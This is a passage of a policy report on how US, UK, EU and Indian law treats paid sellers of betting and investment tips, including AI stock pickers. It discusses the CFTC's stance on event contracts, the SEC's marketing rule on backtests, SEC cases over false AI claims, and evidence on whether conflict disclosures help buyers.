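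Agents that place trades are easier to classify. Under the CFTC's rule, a company that can trade futures or similar contracts for a client without asking each time is directing the client's account, and cannot use the exemption from registration. The CFTC argued in 2000 that directing an account goes beyond speech, so requiring registration raises no First Amendment problem.

### Picks on event contracts

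The CFTC argues that Kalshi contracts are swaps, a legal category that includes contracts whose payment depends on an event with economic consequences. If it is right, someone who sells picks on these contracts is probably a commodity trading advisor, because advice on swaps counts as trading advice. A seller who sends everyone the same picks would then be exempt from registration under the CFTC's rule of 2000 but still subject to the fraud rules. This conclusion is an inference from that rule and the CFTC's view of the contracts. The CFTC's main statements on prediction markets in 2026 concern exchanges, states and traders with inside information, not people who sell picks.

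The CFTC's authority over sports contracts is in dispute. *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the conflict. In September 2025, CFTC staff warned exchanges to be careful with sports contracts. The chairman, Michael Selig, had that advisory withdrawn in January 2026, and in April the CFTC and the Justice Department sued Connecticut, Illinois and Arizona to stop them from applying their gambling laws to the exchanges.

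Judges have disagreed. One federal district court held that sports contracts are not swaps because they depend on the "outcome" of an event, not its "occurrence". The CFTC asked the appeal court to overturn that decision. In a New Jersey case, an appeal court found that Kalshi had a reasonable chance of showing that federal law overrides the state's gambling laws, although one judge dissented. In October the CFTC proposed rules codifying its claim to exclusive authority over sports, politics and culture contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

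If the states win the dispute, a tip on a Kalshi football contract becomes an ordinary betting tip, and the CFTC's ban on fraud by trading advisors no longer protects the buyer. The same seller's tips on inflation contracts might still fall under the CFTC's rules.

The CFTC has been clearer about inside information. Its enforcement staff issued an advisory in February 2026 after Kalshi punished two of its users. One was a political candidate who seemed in social media videos to be trading on his own candidacy, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). The other was an editor whom Kalshi suspended for two years and ordered to pay $20,397.58, including $5,397.58 in trading profits, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*.

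For event contracts, the CFTC relies on its Rule 180.1, which bans deception and manipulation. The rule generally allows trading on private knowledge, since futures markets have always depended on people such as farmers who know their own business, but it forbids using information taken in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. A seller who offers "inside information" on an event contract is therefore usually offering something either false or legally risky to trade on.

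On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed new protections for the public. *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (Newsroom America, 2026) links them to the growing number of ordinary people in the CFTC's markets. The proposal covers exchanges' marketing and incentive programmes and is open for comment for 60 days (CoinLab, *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule*, 2026). It would make exchanges liable for marketing by third parties, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges* (2026). If the CFTC adopts that part, exchanges that pay tipsters to bring in customers will have to care about what those tipsters claim. That part would do little about tipsters who earn their money from subscriptions and take none from exchanges.

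### Sports tipsters and affiliates

US states license bookmakers, and several also regulate affiliates. A person who only sells picks usually needs no gambling licence, because they take no bets. Nevada comes closer than most states to regulating the sale of picks. Its telemarketing law requires sellers to register if they phone people to offer information or opinions about sporting events.

New Jersey requires affiliates who earn a share of a bookmaker's revenue to hold a fuller licence than those who earn a flat fee. Massachusetts bans revenue-share deals, so affiliates there do not earn more when their followers lose. They can still earn a fixed sum for each new customer, which gives them a reason to make betting look easier than it is.

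Maryland tried to deal with false records in a 2023 law that lets its gaming regulator use an independent evaluator to assess and rate people who publish betting advice. An evaluator who has a tipster's complete history can catch a fake record, but a rating based on one season would still mostly reflect luck.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices throughout the United States, and states have similar laws. These laws cover invented win rates, fake customer reviews and also undisclosed payments, because the Federal Trade Commission expects people who recommend a product to disclose any connection with its seller that would affect how much others trust them. The opposite-picks scheme, in which a seller sends opposing picks to different people, becomes deceptive when the seller presents the surviving record as evidence of skill. But someone who receives ten correct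 picks has no reason to complain until the eleventh fails, and probably never learns about the other recipients.

No rule like the one in *Capital Gains* protects people who buy sports picks. Suppose a tipster bets $1,000 on a team at even money and then sends the pick to subscribers, whose bets shift the odds until the other team pays a profit of $110 on every $100 staked. The tipster can now bet $952 on the other team and collect about $2,000 whichever team wins, for a guaranteed profit of about $48. This would be scalping if done with shares, but with sports bets it is generally legal as long as the tipster doesn't lie about it. The CFTC might try to use Rule 180.1 against a tipster who did this secretly on an exchange such as Kalshi.

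In the UK, tipsters don't need a licence from the Gambling Commission because they don't provide gambling. The advertising code, enforced by the Advertising Standards Authority, requires them to have evidence for any objective claim, including claims of past profits, before they publish it. The authority can order a tipster to withdraw an advertisement but can't impose a fine, so it refers persistent offenders to consumer-protection officials. Bookmakers also put pressure on the affiliates they pay, because the Gambling Commission holds licensed bookmakers responsible for their affiliates' conduct.

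### Share tips in the UK, the EU and India

The UK is stricter than the United States on who may sell share tips. Advising people on the merits of particular investments is a regulated activity, and a newsletter or website is excluded only if its main purpose is neither to give such advice nor to lead people to trade. The SEC argued for much the same test in *Lowe* and lost. A paid service that only recommends shares would therefore generally need FCA authorisation in the UK but not registration in the United States. Promoting investments without authorisation or the approval of an authorised firm is also a crime in the UK. In 2024 the FCA charged nine people, some of them reality television stars, over Instagram promotions of a currency-trading scheme.

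The EU licenses personal advice but relies more on disclosure for impersonal tips. Its Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces investment recommendations to present them fairly and disclose their interests. It also treats scalping as market manipulation when someone takes a position, voices an opinion in the media and profits from the effect on the price without disclosing the conflict. This avoids the problem White saw in the US approach, because the duty to disclose applies whether or not the publisher is an adviser. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

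India requires registration for impersonal tips as well as personal ones. Its securities regulator, SEBI, registers "investment advisers", who advise individual clients, and "research analysts", who publish recommendations. Since 2024 it has also barred the firms it regulates from working with unregistered people who give advice or promise returns. Some sellers respond by calling their advice education. In December 2025 SEBI issued an interim order against the trading teacher Avadhut Sathe and his academy, accusing them of giving unregistered share advice in what they presented as training courses. It ordered the seizure of ₹546 crore, or about $60 million.

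Requiring all sellers to register gives a regulator a list of them and makes it easier to act against unregistered ones. It can also falsely reassure customers, which Cryptoaiml exploited with its SEC filing.

### Worthless tips from honest sellers

Licences were one of Akerlof's remedies for adverse selection, but they work only if good sellers can get them more easily than bad ones. In the earlier example, ten skilled bettors could each earn $40,000 by betting alone, and each seller has 1,000 subscribers. The skilled bettors stay until a 66th unskilled seller enters. If every seller needed a licence that cost $5,000 a year and required only a clean criminal record, skilled bettors would need an income of $45,000 to stay, so they would leave sooner, when the 57th unskilled seller entered. The licence would keep out people with criminal records, but other unskilled sellers would still make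 a large profit after paying for it.

A licence that required proof of skill would better separate skilled sellers from unskilled ones, but skilled newcomers would need years of bets to qualify, and some unskilled applicants would pass by luck.

Penalties for fraud work better than a flat licence fee because they cost liars more than honest sellers. They make it riskier to sell with an invented track record, a hidden payment or a secret plan to trade against followers. They don't deter a seller who believes in a worthless model and reports every result. Some of these sellers will make a profit by luck and can truthfully advertise it.

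The law also allows a publisher to keep the best signals for private use and sell the rest. A registered adviser must put clients' interests first and would at least have to disclose the practice. Under *Lowe*, a newsletter publisher has no such duty to subscribers, and there may be no false statement to punish if the publisher doesn't claim to sell every signal.

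## What AI advisers must disclose and whether disclosure helps

Newsletter publishers owe their subscribers few duties, but some sellers must explain their advertised results or disclose who pays them. Most of these requirements help buyers understand their legal position or catch an outright lie, though few help them judge whether a pick has an edge.

### Results that no account earned

Hypothetical performance means returns shown in marketing that no real account earned, such as backtests, projections and the results of computer-generated model portfolios. US investment advisers registered with the SEC have had to follow its marketing rule since 4 November 2022, according to the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026). The rule allows them to show hypothetical performance only if they have policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals, explain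 the criteria and assumptions behind the results, and explain the risks of relying on them (SEC, *Investment Adviser Marketing*, Federal Register, 2021).

The first condition matters most for consumer products. The SEC thinks advisers generally cannot meet it in mass-market advertisements, because they know nothing about the people who will see them. Most enforcement cases under the rule have involved hypothetical performance, according to the Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*.

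The SEC's reasoning resembles the argument about lucky records, since it notes that an adviser can generate thousands of model portfolios and advertise only the best, or keep adjusting a strategy until its past results look attractive. Advisers should therefore disclose, for example, that they produced dozens of other results under different assumptions. But "dozens" is too vague for a buyer to correct for luck. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.9 over four years passes the deflated Sharpe ratio test if it was the best of 24 attempts but fails if it was the best of 96, and "dozens" could describe either number.

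Advisers who show real results must generally cover the past one, five and ten years, but those who show hypothetical results can choose the period. In its first case under the marketing rule, in August 2023, the SEC charged Titan, an adviser that operates through an app, with misleading investors by advertising annualized returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the first three weeks of a hypothetical account would repeat for a whole year, so a three-week gain of about 21% would be enough to produce that figure. Titan paid a penalty of $850,000.

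An adviser cannot turn a model portfolio into a real one by investing a token amount in it. The SEC expects the adviser to invest enough to show that it is not evading the rule, or to have other evidence that it intends to offer the strategy. This makes it harder to launch a hundred AI pickers with $100 each and advertise the best performer as a real account.

The marketing rule covers only advisers who must register with the SEC. It leaves out most publishers who send everyone the same tips, though they are the sellers most likely to rely on backtests. An AI app that sends everyone the same tips can probably show a ten-year backtest to millions of people, as long as it isn't fraudulent, while a registered adviser with the same backtest generally cannot.

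The rule also exempts interactive tools that estimate how likely investment outcomes are. The user must enter information, and the adviser must describe the method and its limits, explain that results may vary, disclose whether the tool favours certain investments, and state that the outcomes are hypothetical. An AI assistant that estimates whether someone's savings will last through retirement could qualify. One that picks shares would have trouble qualifying, because the SEC warns advisers not to suggest that an interactive tool can by itself determine what to buy or sell.

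Brokers follow separate rules set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which bans most projections of performance. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC approved a new exception in October 2026, with conditions much like the SEC's own. Brokers must also keep records of where each projection came from. FINRA had planned to require a reasonable basis for each projection and a statement of whether it was net of fees, but dropped both requirements after comments. State regulators wanted brokers to show projections to ordinary investors only when recommending an investment, according to the Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*. The approved rule has no such limit, although FINRA does not expect brokers to use projections in mass advertising.

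The CFTC relies on a warning instead of restricting the audience. Anyone who advertises simulated results for futures trading, even if exempt from registration, must include a prescribed warning that the results do not represent actual trading, may overstate or understate the effect of thin markets, and come from a program designed with the benefit of hindsight. A seller whose model was trained on data from the test period prints the same warning as one whose backtest has no such leak, so the warning cannot help a buyer choose between them.

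Standard warnings also seem to have little effect on how people invest. In an experiment published in 2010, Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha tested the usual caution in US fund advertisements, that past performance does not guarantee future results. The caution did not make people less willing to invest in a fund with high past returns, but a blunter warning that high returns generally do not persist did.

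### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases against investment advisers for making false claims about their use of AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, had claimed to use clients' data and machine learning to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such system. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

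That October, the SEC brought a case against Rimar Capital, which had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors by overstating its use of AI to trade. In February 2025 the SEC set up a unit for technology fraud, including fraud that uses AI. Its later cases over fake trading platforms were more about theft than exaggeration.

A firm can avoid this kind of charge by using the AI it advertises. If Delphia had fed its clients' data into a model with no edge, its description of the system would have been true. Registered advisers must be able to support their factual claims if the SEC asks, so a promise to beat the market could still get them into trouble. But a seller can truthfully write "our AI analyses 10,000 data points a day" even if its picks perform badly.

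In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that went beyond disclosure. Brokers and advisers who used predictive technology to guide investors would have had to eliminate or neutralize any conflict of interest that put the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. For example, a broker paid for trading volume could not have just disclosed this while its AI agent encouraged customers to trade every day. Critics argued that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Advisers and brokers still have their older duties, under which they can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it.

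### General chatbots and their disclaimers

According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the UK does not regulate general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the regulator's remit. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), the solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's view of general chatbots and argues that it needs serious scrutiny. Under this distinction, users can get much the same recommendation from both kinds of product but have legal protection with only one.

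In an FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. The survey also found that 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on AI output, though fewer may actually do it. Each figure could be off by nearly four percentage points through chance alone.

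Still, 73% of the same people knew that AI can give wrong information. A separate survey for the FCA in April asked 5,026 users of financial services about a case in which a general AI tool gave advice on investment options. Only 40% knew that there was no formal way to seek redress, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

In a speech on 19 October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their financial information and advice. She set no deadline. Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that the regulator would not push for new laws. In November the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social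 media platforms that offer AI agents in finance. It warned firms to communicate transparently (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*).

A good disclaimer could correct the mistake that 44% of young investors made. It would not help them decide whether a tip has an edge, because good and bad tips would carry the same disclaimer. It might even help a bad paid service, because a customer who learns that ChatGPT is unregulated may prefer an authorised product. The FCA's authorisation does not show that a firm's forecasts beat the market.

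In the EU, the AI Act has since 2 August 2026 required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This adds little for subscribers to an AI stock picker, who already know they are using AI. The Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring but not investment advice. Under more specific guidance that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published in May 2024, investment firms should tell clients clearly what role AI plays in the firms' decisions, and must still act in clients' best interests. The guidance also covers employees who use public chatbots on their own initiative. It does not apply to betting apps, because ordinary bets are not investments.

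### What a buyer would need to know

Disclosure reduces adverse selection only if good and bad sellers have to give different answers. Many sellers state that they "may hold positions" in the shares they mention, which doesn't separate them because it is true of an investor with most of their savings in the share, a scalper about to sell it, and someone who owns a single share. A more useful statement would give the seller's stake in each pick, when they bought, and whether they withhold any signals. The size of the stake matters because a seller with no edge can pay for small losing bets out of subscription income.

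The number of people who receive a pick matters because they compete for a limited amount at a good price. Suppose a seller recommends a contract at 50 cents that is really worth 53, and $20,000 worth is on offer for less than 53. If 1,000 subscribers each try to spend $50, only 400 can buy at a price that gives them any gain before fees. With 200 subscribers, all of them could. A seller can easily disclose the number of subscribers, but it understates how many people get the pick if other products use the same AI model and give the same picks. Sellers should therefore also name the model they use.

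The model's version and training cutoff show how much of a backtest covers events the model could not have memorized. For a recent model, that may be only a few months. The version also shows whether the model now on sale produced the live record. A vendor who replaces the model every four months never has more than four months of live results for the current one, though the chart on its website may cover three years.

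Advisers could name their AI model and its training cutoff without revealing a trading secret. In its 2020 explanation of the marketing rule, the SEC asks only for a general description of an adviser's method, not confidential details. Its discussion of backtests does not mention a model's training data. A registered adviser could reasonably treat the cutoff as one of the assumptions it must explain, but the SEC has not listed it as one.

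The most useful disclosure is a full live record, with every pick since launch, the price available to customers, and the results of any products the seller has closed. The marketing rule already stops advisers from leaving out similar real portfolios when that would make the results look materially better, but hypothetical results are exempt. A seller should also disclose how many backtests it ran for a product, since a buyer needs that number to judge the best result.

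Sellers should also disclose how they earn money. "We may earn a commission" could mean a fixed fee for each new customer or a share of what customers lose. A bettor who reads "we receive 30% of your losses" learns that the app earns more when its picks are bad. Customers can use the number of subscribers or the size of a track record without judging the seller's motives, but information about payments helps them only if they know how far to discount the advice.

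### Advice from people who admit a conflict

People often discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest too little. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
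|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4, but the volunteers increased their discount by less than $3, so their estimates ended up higher than if they had not known about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly because they expected the discount and partly because disclosure made them feel entitled to look after themselves.

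Later experiments had mixed results. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosure had no clear effect.

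These results suggest that disclosure might work better for an app than for a human adviser. Few people worry about offending an app, and they usually decide alone. Disclosing a conflict in an app's terms of service does not make the software feel entitled to exaggerate, although the company behind it can still change the picks. The benefit found in 2014 also seems relevant, because an app can drop its referral deals more easily than a salaried salesperson can change how they are paid. Nobody has shown this for AI tip sellers, and the experiments lasted only minutes.

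Disclosure can also push customers toward a worse deal. In a 2004 study for the Federal Trade Commission, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the terms of two loans. When the terms included the mortgage broker's compensation, more people chose the more expensive loan. Many seemed to treat the compensation as an extra cost, even though the total cost of the loan already included it. The same could happen with tips if only some sellers had to disclose payments. A free odds-comparison site that discloses its referral fees might lose customers to a $30 service that earns no referral fees but whose picks have no edge.

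### Publishing how many customers lose

Since August 2018, EU rules have required each broker that sells contracts for difference (CFDs) to state the percentage of its retail accounts that lost money over the past 12 months and to update it every three months. National regulators later made the requirement permanent. A CFD is a bet with a broker on the change in an asset's price, usually made with borrowed money. ESMA reported in 2018 that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client.

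The figure is much better than a general warning because it differs between brokers and includes trading costs. But it is hard to tell whether it has protected anyone, because ESMA introduced it on the same day as limits on borrowing, and either could have caused a later fall in losses. Limits on borrowing do seem to work. Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek found that a US cap on borrowing for retail currency trading cut losses by 40% for traders who had borrowed heavily. Brokers' warnings still commonly show that around 70% of accounts lose money, but this does not prove that the warnings fail, since some people may have read them and never opened an account.

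If tip services published the percentage of their subscribers who lost money, the figure should cover as long a period as possible, because subscribers who follow the same picks win or lose together. In a lucky year, a service whose picks are no better than coin flips could truthfully report that hardly any of its subscribers had lost money. Suppose subscribers pay $30 a month and stake $50 on each of 20 picks a month at −110. Over one year, a subscriber has an 11% chance of coming out ahead if the picks are coin flips, and about a 50% chance if they win 54% of the time. For subscribers who stay five years, the chance of coming out ahead on coin-flip picks falls to about 0.3%.

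Most newsletter publishers can't see what their subscribers earn from trading or betting. Brokers and bookmakers can, as can services that connect to customers' accounts. A regulator could start with those firms and ask them to report results separately for customers who used their AI assistant. A difference in results wouldn't necessarily be due to the assistant, because the customers who chose to use it might have done worse than others anyway.

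Showing fees in dollars may have more effect than showing percentages. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011) tested different disclosures to users of payday loans, which are short, expensive loans that many borrowers renew repeatedly. Showing borrowers how the fees added up in dollars over several months reduced their borrowing by about 11% over the next four months. A tip service could similarly show that its $30 monthly fee adds up to $360 a year, whether or not the picks earn anything.

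### Who bears the cost

The case against compulsory disclosure is that it may drive out the skilled sellers it is supposed to help. They have the most to lose by revealing their methods, and they can go back to trading for themselves. Disclosure rules are less likely to drive out fraudsters, who ignore them, or unskilled sellers, who have no secret to protect.

Publishing tomorrow's picks would destroy their value, but a seller can publish them after the match or after customers have had time to trade. Even past picks are riskier to publish if the strategy follows steady rules, because a rival could work out the rules from a long history. Mutual funds, which must regularly publish their holdings, offer some evidence on copying. Mary Margaret Frank, James Poterba and colleagues (2004) studied hypothetical "copycat" funds that bought the published holdings of expensive American funds in the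 1990s. After expenses, the copycats earned about as much as the originals. The copycats had lower costs, however, so this result may be due more to the originals' fees than to copied signals.

A public record can also help skilled sellers more than it costs them. In the earlier example, ten skilled bettors leave the market when a 66th unskilled seller enters. Suppose every seller must publish a record of 500 bets, and customers subscribe only if it shows a profit. About 89% of skilled sellers would show one, compared with 15% of unskilled sellers. The skilled bettors would stay until there were roughly 330 unskilled sellers, even though a skilled bettor would earn nothing after a losing year. If an audit of the record cost each seller $5,000 a year, that number would fall to about 290, still far more than under a licence that cost the same but didn't test skill.

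The calculation assumes that each unskilled seller has one record. Someone who launches seven services under different names can expect one of them to pass, so the seller must also disclose the other six. Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so they are a heavier burden for a newcomer with 50 subscribers than for a company with 50,000. A regulator could exempt small sellers, but then a large seller might split its business into small ones.

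Economists have also argued that compulsory disclosure is unnecessary, because good sellers will volunteer their records. If the best seller publishes a record, customers assume that the others have something to hide, so the second-best seller publishes too, and so on down to the worst. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman developed this reasoning in 1981. It requires customers to be suspicious of sellers who publish nothing, and many are not. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people with bad information usually withheld it, and that the people they were dealing with were not suspicious enough when they did. A regulator could make missing records easier to notice by requiring every seller to fill in the same short form, so that a service without a live record would have to print "none" where its competitors print their results.
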